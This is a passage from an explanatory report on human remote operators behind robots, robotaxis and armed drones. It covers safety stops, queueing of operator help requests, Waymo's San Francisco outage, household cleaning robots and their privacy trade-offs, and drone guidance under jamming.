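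Since a needless stop usually does less harm than a missed one, it makes sense to let almost anyone stop a robot but only a few people restart it. Both G1 systems worked roughly like this. At the conveyor, anyone could trigger a stop, but the robot couldn't move again until someone had cleared the cause and confirmed a reset. In the switch experiment, the operator had to recalibrate the arm and give an explicit command after each automatic return.

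A safety limit can sometimes prevent an operator from helping someone. If a person has collapsed against the kitchen door, a filter that keeps the robot's hands away from people will stop the operator from pulling them clear. Liu and colleagues' method suggests a narrow exception, in which the operator names one thing the robot may touch and every other limit still applies. The operator could permit contact with the person's arm while keeping the caps on force and speed. The limits that keep the robot upright should remain in place even then, because a 100 kg humanoid could fall on the person it was meant to help.

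Limits can also conflict. If a child is on one side of the arm and a hot pan is on the other, there may be no movement that keeps a safe distance from both. Lee and colleagues note that a filter can relax its rules to find a workable movement, but may then lose its safety guarantee. The designer has to decide beforehand which limit to relax first, and in this case it should be the one around the pan.

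### Unauthorised access

An intruder who gains control of the robot's computer may be able to change the safety limits as well as move the arm, so the safety layer has to check both who sent a command and what it would do. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1. Someone within radio range could use it to take full control of a robot's computer, and a compromised robot could pass the attack on to others nearby. Unitree said later that month that it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates.

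An update can fix one security flaw, but a safety filter that runs on the same computer as the network software remains exposed to other flaws. A separate safety computer that accepts no changes over the network would be harder to disable. On a humanoid, though, a controlled stop depends on the balancing software, which an intruder may already have altered. The robot therefore also needs a switch that cuts motor power directly, even though using it will probably make the robot fall.

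## One operator for many machines

A company that replaces a shop worker with a robot and a remote operator still pays for one person's time, though it may save money if the operator lives where wages are lower. If an operator costs $30 an hour, each hour of robot work needs $30 of human labour when the operator runs one robot and $1 when the operator looks after 30. One operator can look after that many only if the robots seldom need help.

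### Estimating how many robots one person can serve

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it. The number of robots one person can serve is the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

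A robot that works alone for 29 minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 30. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood later related the estimate to activity time, which is how long a robot stays at work, and described how to measure it.

An operator who reached this limit would have no free time. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) starts from the same idea, that autonomy gives the operator free time and each extra robot uses up some of it.

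The formula is usually too optimistic. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that it assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator serves one robot after another and never answers a false alarm. But when the robot used conformal prediction in the *INSIGHT* experiments, only about a third of its requests were necessary, a rate that would triple the operator's work. Operators also check on robots that don't need it. Someone who expects trouble after 10 minutes will check then, even if the robot could have managed for 30.

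Finally, the formula treats the robots as independent, so that one robot's trouble says nothing about the others.

### Average load and sudden queues

Suppose 100 robots each ask for help twice an hour, and each request takes one minute. That makes 200 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 3.3 operators busy on average. If operators also need 15 seconds to understand each scene, the figure rises to 4.2.

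Four operators could in theory handle the original load, but requests don't arrive evenly. The waiting times below come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes requests arrive independently and their lengths vary randomly around one minute. The last column shows what happens if all 100 robots send a request at once and each request takes exactly a minute.

| Operators | Requests that have to wait | Average wait | Time to clear the queue if all ask at once |
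|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 59 s | 25 min |
| 5 | 33% | 12 s | 20 min |
| 6 | 15% | 3 s | 17 min |
| 10 | 0.2% | Under 0.1 s | 10 min |

Adding a fifth operator cuts the ordinary wait by four-fifths but shortens the sudden queue by only five minutes. Ten operators would have almost nothing to do on a normal day, yet the last robots in a sudden queue would still wait nine minutes. A company that bases its staffing on everyday waiting times can therefore seem well prepared but be badly short of operators when something affects every robot at once.

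### What Waymo's remote staff may do

Robotaxi fleets are the best documented, largely because US politicians and regulators demanded answers from the companies in early 2026. Nearly all of these companies say they use remote assistance, not remote driving. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that a truck acts on a remote specialist's advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. A remote driver, by contrast, steers and brakes, so any delay in the link directly affects where the vehicle goes.

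Waymo gave Markey a similar account of its robotaxis. Its agents don't watch particular cars. When a car sends a request, the system passes it to an available agent with the right training, who usually finishes within seconds and returns to the pool. The tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. In the meantime, the car continues to drive or wait autonomously. It can reject the agent's advice, and in most cases it resolves the problem before the agent answers.

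A separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, deals with crashes, police and towing. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, the team can also prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. This is the only tool that comes close to remote driving, and Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training.

At that time Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any moment and more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. The true ratio varies by the hour with the number of cars on the road. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the service had since spread to 13 operating areas by November, up from six cities in February, and that Waymo stopped driving on freeways after a ban in California.

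These figures don't show how often the cars need help. Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If all 70 agents worked without pause and spent 30 seconds on each request, they could answer one for roughly every three miles driven. The real rate could be anywhere below that. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose their rates, so outsiders can't calculate their fan-out. Motional said that unusual static obstacles had fallen from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to 6 per cent, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

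### Tesla and Vay

Tesla gives its remote staff more control. They can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, and as a last resort drive it directly. Tesla told Markey that an operator can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can't exceed 10 mph. The purpose is to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. At 10 mph a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 ms, so delay matters even at low speed. Tesla didn't disclose its delay.

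Vay, a Berlin company, routinely drives cars remotely. In the service it opened in Las Vegas in 2024, a remote driver brings an empty rental car to a customer, who drives it until a remote driver collects it. The remote driver handles only one moving car at a time, but can serve several customers in turn. If delivery and collection take 10 minutes each and the customer keeps the car for two hours, the whole rental takes 140 minutes and needs a remote driver for 20 of them, so the fan-out is 140 ÷ 20 = 7. Vay doesn't need self-driving cars to achieve this because the customer does most of the driving.

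### Operators in other countries

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no remote staff abroad at the other six companies.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Usual shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 9 hours | Agents may log out when tired |
| Tesla | Texas and California | 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus lunch |
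| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | 12 hours | Lunch and others |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 7 hours 45 minutes | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus lunch |

Critics of the Philippine centres raise concerns about distance, security and agents' knowledge of American roads. On distance, the median one-way delay is 250 ms from the Philippines and 150 ms from the US centres. An extra tenth of a second would matter a lot to a remote driver, but hardly at all to an agent who takes several seconds to answer a query from a stationary car.

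The objection about knowledge seems stronger. Waymo requires its Philippine agents to hold a Philippine driving licence, but not a US one, and trains them in the road rules of the places they serve. The senator's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one. Good training could make up for the lack of a US licence, but outsiders would need the agents' error rates to judge whether it does. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that a second member of Congress, Carter, asked the Transportation Department to investigate the centres.

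Waymo hires these agents through contractors, and its letter describes their qualifications in detail but not their pay. More is known about what operators of shop robots earn. The news site Rest of World reported in 2025 that about 60 people in Manila looked after robots that restocked shelves in Japanese convenience stores and were made by Telexistence, a Tokyo company. Each operator watched about 50 robots, put on a headset to take over when one dropped something, and earned roughly $250 to $315 a month. Operators reportedly had to step in about 4 per cent of the time. This is more likely a share of the robots' attempts than of their working hours, because 4 per cent of the working hours of 50 robots would keep two people busy.

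An operator who earns $300 a month and oversees 50 robots costs $6 per robot a month. Paying ten times as much would add $54 per robot a month, which is probably small compared with the cost of the machine. Cheap labour abroad therefore matters most while robots still need a lot of help.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights failed across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that they may cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, when it had far fewer cars.

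The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with the state regulator (2026) and the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark. For several hours Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble. |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. |
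| 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power. |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a stalled Waymo car. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to another fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service. |
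| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about the cars. |

Waymo's filing doesn't explain why the requests surged at about five o'clock. The sun had just set, which may be part of the reason.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, nearly two per car, that lasted two minutes or more and in which, by the regulator's definition, a car can't proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, both counted these stops as cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled vehicles. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo's staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. The company knows of two more that emergency workers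 moved, while the city documented at least four.

The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymos blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. City officials warn that their records undercount the problem because staff were busy with the emergency. They also warn that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

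The queue explains much of this. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once, and each had needed 30 seconds of an agent's time, seventy agents working on nothing else would have needed about six minutes to answer them. But a car that has crossed one dark junction soon reaches another and may ask again, so the queue refills as the agents empty it. Stalled cars also hold up other traffic, which causes more stops. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a comment noting that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if each agent sees only one car and one request. The hotline failed in the same way, because the event that stalled the cars also prompted the calls about them.

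Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was a failure of operational management, not of software. The distinction is useful because the cars could mostly cross dark junctions, and did so more than 7,000 times that day. But the rule for when a car should send a request to remote staff was part of the software, and Waymo had designed it for a small fleet and kept using it after the fleet grew.

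Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. This should shorten the queue, but it also means fewer human checks when the streets are most confusing. The company says the 7,000 crossings passed without incident, but some of them followed an agent's confirmation, so they don't show how safely the cars would cross with fewer checks.

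Waymo also told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers. It maintained that the location of its agents had played no part in the failure. That is plausible, since an extra tenth of a second of delay makes almost no difference when a car waits several minutes for an answer. The number of agents available may have contributed, but SFCTA records that Waymo declined to give the supervisors its ratio of operators to cars.

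An earthquake could be harder to handle than the power cut, which left roads passable and the cars able to contact their agents. It could block streets and bring down the phone network as well. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. City officials asked for compulsory emergency plans, joint exercises and data on where cars stall and for how long.

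A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires driverless car companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) describes another law, which sets fines of up to $10,000 if a driverless car obstructs emergency workers for more than 30 minutes and strengthens the requirements for operator support from 2028. Neither law by itself ensures that enough agents will be free to respond when the cars request help.

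### Approvals made in seconds

On an ordinary day the agents answer quickly, but a quick answer isn't always a useful check. People watching traffic videos needed 7 to 20 seconds to work out accurately where the surrounding cars were. An agent who answers in five seconds can probably tell whether a traffic light is dark, but may not have worked out whether it is safe to cross. Waymo assesses its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them a reason to be quick.

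They also see many requests for which "yes" is the right answer. If the car's plan is safe in 990 cases out of 1,000, an agent who approves everything without looking will be right 99 per cent of the time. A supervisor who reviews 50 of that agent's answers at random has a 60 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. Waymo already uses recordings of real events in training. Mixing recorded unsafe cases into an agent's live work would show much more reliably than random reviews whether the agent is paying attention.

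The companies' main reassurance is that the car can reject bad advice. This works when the car can check the advice with its own sensors. In one case Waymo cites, the car didn't take a path an agent had suggested because a cyclist was about to enter it. But a car often requests help because its sensor data is unclear, so it may have no way to check the answer. The senator's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an agent gave it incorrect information. The agent wasn't steering, but the incorrect information led the car to pass the bus.

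## Remote operators behind household and workplace robots

The operator of a household robot sees inside a person's home, whereas an agent who helps a driverless car sees a public street. The household operator also usually does much more of the work. Companies differ on when the operator connects and how much say the resident has in it.

### NEO: the owner schedules the operator

NEO is a soft-bodied, 66-pound (30 kg) humanoid robot made by the Californian company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month to rent. In late 2025, 1X planned to have operators in VR headsets do the chores that the AI couldn't manage, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. 1X calls this Expert Mode. The owner lists the difficult chores and schedules the sessions. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) gives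 cleaning the bathroom and vacuuming as examples.

Owners can also limit what the operator sees. PC Gamer's *I have no mouth and I must clean* reports that they can mark no-go zones, which the software stops the robot from entering, and that 1X can blur residents in the operator's view. Under the company's own limits, NEO also can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, according to 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich.

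The owner decides in advance when a remote operator may take control. This protects privacy but makes the robot less useful. If an operator may connect only between 2 and 3 p.m., a robot that gets stuck under the table at 11 a.m. has to wait three hours for help.

How much NEO does by itself is harder to establish. In a demonstration for the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025, it did nothing autonomously. Børnich said that when it shipped in 2026 it would do most household tasks autonomously, though not all of them well. Sandoval notes in *Humanoid home robots are on the market* that 1X later announced a software update that it said would reduce human involvement. By July 2026, NEO had new hands that could sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026) judged in *Home robots can already walk* that it still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

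That month *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported that NEO would reach American homes at the end of the year and that operators would control it at first. In October the Russian article *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) described NEO as on sale but still controlled by an operator in a headset. It is unclear whether any customer had received one by early December. If these accounts are right, the first owners' robots will be much less autonomous than Børnich forecast.

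### Tau: an operator on every visit

Tau Robotics sells cleaning visits and keeps the robots. Frandino reported for Reuters in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (October 2026) that the company is betting that humanoids can cope with cluttered homes, where earlier automation struggled. The service opened in San Francisco at the end of July. In ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026), co-founder Alexander Koch says current AI can't fully control a humanoid, so a person operates it from a central location with help from AI.

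In August Koch said in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robot couldn't climb stairs by itself and that a person usually decided where it should vacuum. By November his co-founder, Cornelia Weinzierl, said it could vacuum and mop without human help. Both statements could be true if the AI pushes the vacuum cleaner and a person picks the area, or the AI may have improved between August and November.

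The most informative test was by an MIT Technology Review reporter, who booked a cleaning without at first saying they were a journalist. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that on the first visit the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl said heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. It still had to copy an operator's movements to make beds and fold laundry.

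The reporter found the robots thorough but slow. In July, Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had told ABC News that he would be very surprised if they could do anything close to useful cleaning. His prediction now looks too pessimistic about what the robot's body can do. The test shows much less about its AI, because people controlled so much of what the robot did.

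### Shops and laundry

Most humanoids work outside the home. Companies deployed 15,000 in 2025, nine-tenths of them in industrial settings, according to a Barclays estimate cited by CBS News. Factory robots aren't necessarily autonomous. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* notes that the large majority of deployed industrial robots follow scripted or teleoperated routines.

Operators of Telexistence's shop robots in Japan seldom have to step in, while Tau's operators supervise every visit. A shop has the same shelves every day and sells bottles in standard sizes, whereas every kitchen is different. Weave Robotics' home robot, Isaac 0, works in conditions closer to a shop's because it has a fixed base and only folds laundry. New Atlas reports that a remote operator still takes over to make the last stage of the fold neat.

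| Robot | What the AI does | What the operator does | When the operator connects |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | Some chores | Chores the AI can't manage | In sessions the owner schedules |
| Tau's cleaners | Vacuuming and mopping, according to Tau | Stairs, beds, laundry and supervision | For the whole visit |
| Isaac 0 | Folding | The last stage of the fold | Near the end of the fold |
| Telexistence's shop robots | Restocking shelves | Recovering from mistakes | When the robot drops something |

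### When owner, operator and company disagree

In an ordinary session, the resident chooses the chore, the operator carries it out or corrects the AI, and the company sets limits that both people must follow. In an emergency, these roles can conflict.

Suppose a Tau operator sees the customer lying on the kitchen floor. The Gadgeteer (2026) reports that the robot has a speaker but that Tau keeps its microphones off, so the operator can ask whether the customer is all right but can't hear the answer. The operator could instead ask the customer to raise a hand, and should call an ambulance if no hand goes up. Calling an ambulance doesn't require moving the robot or breaking any of the customer's limits on it. The operator needs the address, though, so a company that hides addresses from its operators has to give someone on duty a quick way to look them up.

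The case is harder if the customer is unconscious in the bathroom, because only the customer is entitled to lift the limits on where the robot can go. Tau's robots stay out of bathrooms and bedrooms unless the customer opts in, and NEO would stop at a no-go zone. Companies could settle this during set-up by asking customers whether the robot may enter a closed room if someone inside doesn't answer.

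Without that permission, the operator should probably keep the robot out and tell the ambulance crew where to look. The robot could do little for the patient and might do harm. Goldberg warned in CBS News that humanoids are heavy, can fall over and may thrash around as they get up. Blurring can also make it hard to tell whether a person on the floor is unconscious, asleep or doing yoga.

Unsafe requests are easier to settle when the company has foreseen them. If the owner asks NEO to carry a pan of boiling water, the ban on hot things applies even if the operator could do it safely. But an owner might also ask the robot to pour bleach into a bucket that already holds an acidic toilet cleaner, which would give off chlorine gas. Neither bottle is heavy, hot or sharp, and a policy trained to imitate pouring might well carry out the request. An operator who reads the labels can refuse, if the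 company doesn't punish operators for disappointing a customer. The operator should also refuse to search a flatmate's drawers, because the customer's permission doesn't cover the flatmate's belongings.

Tau's operators can also stop the robot. Koch says they watch for people who come too close and can trigger a safety mode that makes the robot lie down on the floor. This mode needs clear floor space and a working connection. The failed first visit showed that heat can disable the operator's equipment, so the resident also needs a way to stop the robot that doesn't depend on the operator.

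### Disclosing that a person is steering

At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots poured drinks and chatted with guests. People were helping to control the robots remotely, but Tesla didn't announce this from the stage, and the press reported it afterwards. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review covered the wider problem of hidden human work behind humanoids.

A hidden operator makes the AI look more capable than it is, which misleads investors and buyers. Goldberg told ABC News that viewers can't tell from a video whether a company has sped it up, prepared the room or put a person behind the scenes. One of Tau's launch videos was sped up.

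The wording of news reports can also mislead readers about whether a robot has a remote operator. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports that a robot from Gatsby, another San Francisco cleaning service, "worked alone in the apartment" for about three hours. Nobody else was in the apartment, but someone could have been operating the robot remotely.

Both household companies have answered this criticism by disclosing that they use remote operators. Tau tells customers that people operate its robots remotely, and Børnich describes the arrangement as a "social contract" that NEO's buyers accept. But residents also need to know when someone is connected. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, urged 1X to be upfront about this. A robot light that turns on whenever a person is watching or steering would also inform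 guests, who haven't read the terms.

A company could tell buyers more by publishing the share of an average visit during which a person steers the robot, and updating that figure as the AI improves. Researchers already report the share of time that people steer, as in the tests of *TEAR*. KQED reports that Mueller, who proposed county permits for commercial humanoids, also wanted data, and hoped the permit records would help officials assess fires, other safety problems and lost jobs.

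### What the AI learns from its operators

Tau originally charged $30 for an hour's cleaning by one robot, and each robot costs $50,000 to make. At that price, a robot would need about 1,700 visits to recover its cost, even if the operators worked for nothing. Tau had completed only a couple of hundred visits in total by November. It was then charging $60 for a weekly visit by two robots and $100 for a single visit.

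The recordings help explain the low price. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) points out that no existing archive shows how hard to press on a mop, so robot companies have to produce that data themselves. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that Tau records video, depth, the robot's own measurements and every motion command the operator sends. Training adjusts the policy until it produces similar commands in similar situations. Corrections are especially useful because each one pairs a situation the AI handled badly with a person's solution.

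The policy may also copy the operator's detours. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the AGIBOT team trained four policies to move two blocks in turn, one with each arm. Each policy learned from 100 recordings, but the team varied how many contained pauses and detours.

| Recordings with detours | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wrist path in the recordings | 0.83 m | 0.88 m | 0.97 m | 1.04 m |
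| Mean wrist path under the policy | 0.94 m | 0.97 m | 1.06 m | 1.13 m |
| Time the policy took | 25.3 s | 28.6 s | 29.5 s | 32.6 s |

Between the first and last columns, the recorded path grew by 0.215 m before rounding and the policy's path by 0.194 m. The policy reproduced about 90 per cent of the extra distance, and it took 29 per cent longer. It reproduced only 45 per cent of the added jerk, a measure of how abruptly the joints' acceleration changes. So a robot can move fairly smoothly and still take an unnecessarily long route.

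The experiment covered one task and one kind of policy, so other robots may keep more or less of a detour. But the result matters for household robots because delay and poor depth perception make operators overshoot and correct themselves. A robot trained on today's visits could repeat those corrections years later, even without an operator or a delay.

Recordings also leave out what the operator knew. In another experiment, the AGIBOT team put a block outside the robot's view and asked operators to pick it up with the nearer hand. When operators already knew where the block was and reached straight for it, the resulting policy chose the correct arm 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. When they first made the robot lean over and look, the policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. An operator who remembers from an earlier visit which cupboard holds the mugs might likewise teach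 the robot to reach without looking.

Companies that pool recordings from many robots also face the problem that two robots' joint sensors may give different readings for the same position. Researchers imitated this by altering the joint readings in 75 of 100 recordings. A policy trained on this mix succeeded in 66.7 per cent of attempts at a delicate task, compared with 63.3 per cent when all the recordings were unaltered. When the researchers altered all 100, the success rate fell to 26.7 per cent. A small set of recordings that match the robot in use may therefore be enough to make the others usable.

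People in the industry disagree about how far training robots by teleoperation can go. In *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, Rudin (2026) argues that operators can't supply enough examples because homes and workplaces keep changing. He estimates that teleoperation datasets are less than a hundred-thousandth the size of those used to train current language and vision models. He would rather have robots learn by trial and error in simulation. Rudin heads Flexion, which sells that approach but has also used teleoperation to help train a robot.

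Crowe thinks 1X should embrace teleoperation, because a remote cleaner would be useful now and would produce the data needed to make the robot autonomous later. Designers can also combine teleoperation with autonomy, as the residual copilot does. Rudin proposes that a fair way to test whether operators are a temporary measure is to ask companies for data showing that their robots need less human help over time.

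### The operators' work

The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoids. If each pour and reset took two minutes, he would do it 240 times in a shift. Training a policy requires many examples of the same action, which makes the job resemble assembly-line work. Rudin writes that companies recruit mostly in lower-wage economies, where people operate robots remotely, film household tasks or walk through buildings wearing cameras.

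Operators who clean homes have more varied work, but it can be hard on the body. Tau's supervisors wear VR goggles, and people in the AGIBOT tests felt discomfort after wearing a headset for about 20 minutes, a third of an hour-long cleaning. Changing operators often would help, but each new one would need time to learn the room and would be another stranger looking into it.

The job may also be short-lived. Koch told CBS News that Tau would phase out its technicians around 2028 or 2029, whereas PYMNTS had reported no stated plan to phase out teleoperation. Rudin argues that operators deserve to know whether autonomy is the goal. The answer also matters for pay, because an operator on an hourly wage is paid once for a movement that the company's robots may repeat for years.

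Tau's founders defend the company's effect on human cleaners. Weinzierl says cleaning jobs have high turnover and a risk of injury, and few people want them. Koch says many early customers had no regular cleaner. Both points may be true of a small pilot, but they would be less reassuring if Tau reached its goal of cleaning whole homes cheaply.

### Privacy and the case for operators

The camera a robot uses to see where to wipe also shows the operator whatever is on the counter. Goldberg gives receipts and bills as examples. Tau doesn't blur faces in the video and stores it until the customer asks for it to be deleted. According to The Gadgeteer, the terms also give Tau a perpetual, worldwide licence to the footage, even after the customer closes the account. Deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

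Børnich has called NEO "safer" than hiring a cleaner. Gizmodo's *Neo wants to usher in the era of robotics slop* objects that customers can vet a cleaner and read reviews, and that cleaners don't wear cameras. Børnich has a point if the worry is theft or assault, since the operator never enters the home. For privacy, Gizmodo has the better argument. A cleaner may notice an unpaid bill and forget it, but a recording keeps the bill legible for anyone who later gains access to the video. (Koch says Tau has "full control" over its data, and the company rules out facial recognition and selling the footage.)

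The companies' stronger arguments are that an operator can keep a clumsy robot away from people, get useful work out of it now and teach it to do more. The safety argument is convincing while robots need as much help as Tau's do. Removing the operator would protect privacy, but the operator is also the person most likely to notice a child behind the robot. Crowe also cites Kyle Vogt, who is building a home robot and points out that people accepted Airbnb and Uber despite early privacy concerns.

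The MarketWatch reporter who tried Tau accepted the trade-off after putting away the mail and taping paper over photographs, but later wondered whether these precautions had been necessary. A customer can prepare this way for a one-hour visit, but doing so would be much harder with a robot that stays in the home. NEO's scheduled sessions at least give the owner some warning.

Safety and usefulness justify giving the operator a live view of the room, but not keeping an unblurred recording indefinitely. The argument for keeping the recording is its value for training, and a robot has little need to recognise a guest's face to learn how to mop. Tau could leave the operator's live picture clear, so that emergencies remain visible, and blur faces before storing the video.

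## Drones that act when the link is lost

An armed drone that loses contact with its operator often can't stop and wait as a household robot can, because the enemy may have cut the link on purpose. If every drone turned back or landed when its link failed, jamming would be a reliable defence. Some armed drones therefore carry software that can finish an attack after the operator has lost contact.

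### How control of a drone is divided

A drone with four rotors stays level because a flight controller adjusts the speed of each motor hundreds of times a second. People can't react that fast, so every operator of such a drone shares control with software, just as the operator of a walking humanoid does. Navigation software can also hold the drone in place or take it along a planned route. Both armies in Ukraine use huge numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose operators wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and usually steer for the whole flight.

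On an armed drone, a person or a program must also pick the target and decide to strike it.

| Kind of drone | Who sets the route | Who picks the target | Who steers the last stretch | If the link fails near the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with a radio link | Operator | Operator | Operator | It usually misses or crashes |
| FPV drone with an optical fibre | Operator | Operator | Operator | It usually misses or crashes, but jamming can't cut the fibre |
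| Drone with last-stretch guidance | Operator | Operator | Software | It continues to the target the operator picked |
| Drone that selects targets | Operator or software | Software | Software | It may keep searching, and strike |
| Civilian camera or delivery drone | Operator or software | – | – | It normally returns or lands |

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, explains that US policy distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether the weapon or a person selects the target. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes the 2012 definition, under which an autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A drone that steers itself into a truck its operator has picked is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it has no link to the operator for the last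 kilometre.

### Why jamming moves decisions on board

Jamming fills the radio channel with noise, so the operator loses the picture, the drone stops receiving commands, or both. An operator can slow down to cope with a delay, but can do nothing once commands stop arriving. Hills and buildings also block the signal when a drone flies low, as it must to hit something on the ground, so the link is especially likely to fail when an FPV drone most needs steering.

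Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view (FPV) drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the operator's skill and the part of the front. Jamming was one of the causes, and it gives armies a strong reason to want drones that can finish their flight without an operator.

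As an alternative to onboard guidance, both armies also fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which lets the operator keep a clear picture and full control. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag or snap. Last-stretch guidance avoids these drawbacks, and it needs less capable software than target selection does because a person has already chosen the target.

### Evidence from Ukraine

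Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army needs five to ten drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it.

Bondar drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and drone companies, so part of this estimate may rest on the companies' claims. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, and units may save their better drones for clearer targets. A hit means only that the drone struck what it was aiming at, which might have been the wrong target.

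Auterion said in July 2025 that it would deliver 33,000 of its guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of that year. The figure doesn't show how many kits flew or how well they worked.

The best-known use of such drones came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones launched from trucks. Ukraine's security service said people steered the drones, but some switched to software after losing their signal and followed a planned route to their assigned targets. The damage to the aircraft is well documented, but the number of drones that finished their flights under software control is not. Only the attackers have described how the software worked.

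There is less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U, which Tan also discusses, could use AI to search for and select targets. That account comes from Russia's opponent. Examining a captured drone can show what its software can do, but not how often the drone has attacked a target that no person chose.

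Activists said in November 2026 that armies had used drones able to strike independently, but only in select instances (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The activists want urgent restrictions and have no obvious reason to play down the problem, so their view that such use is still rare carries some weight.

### An approval that outlives the link

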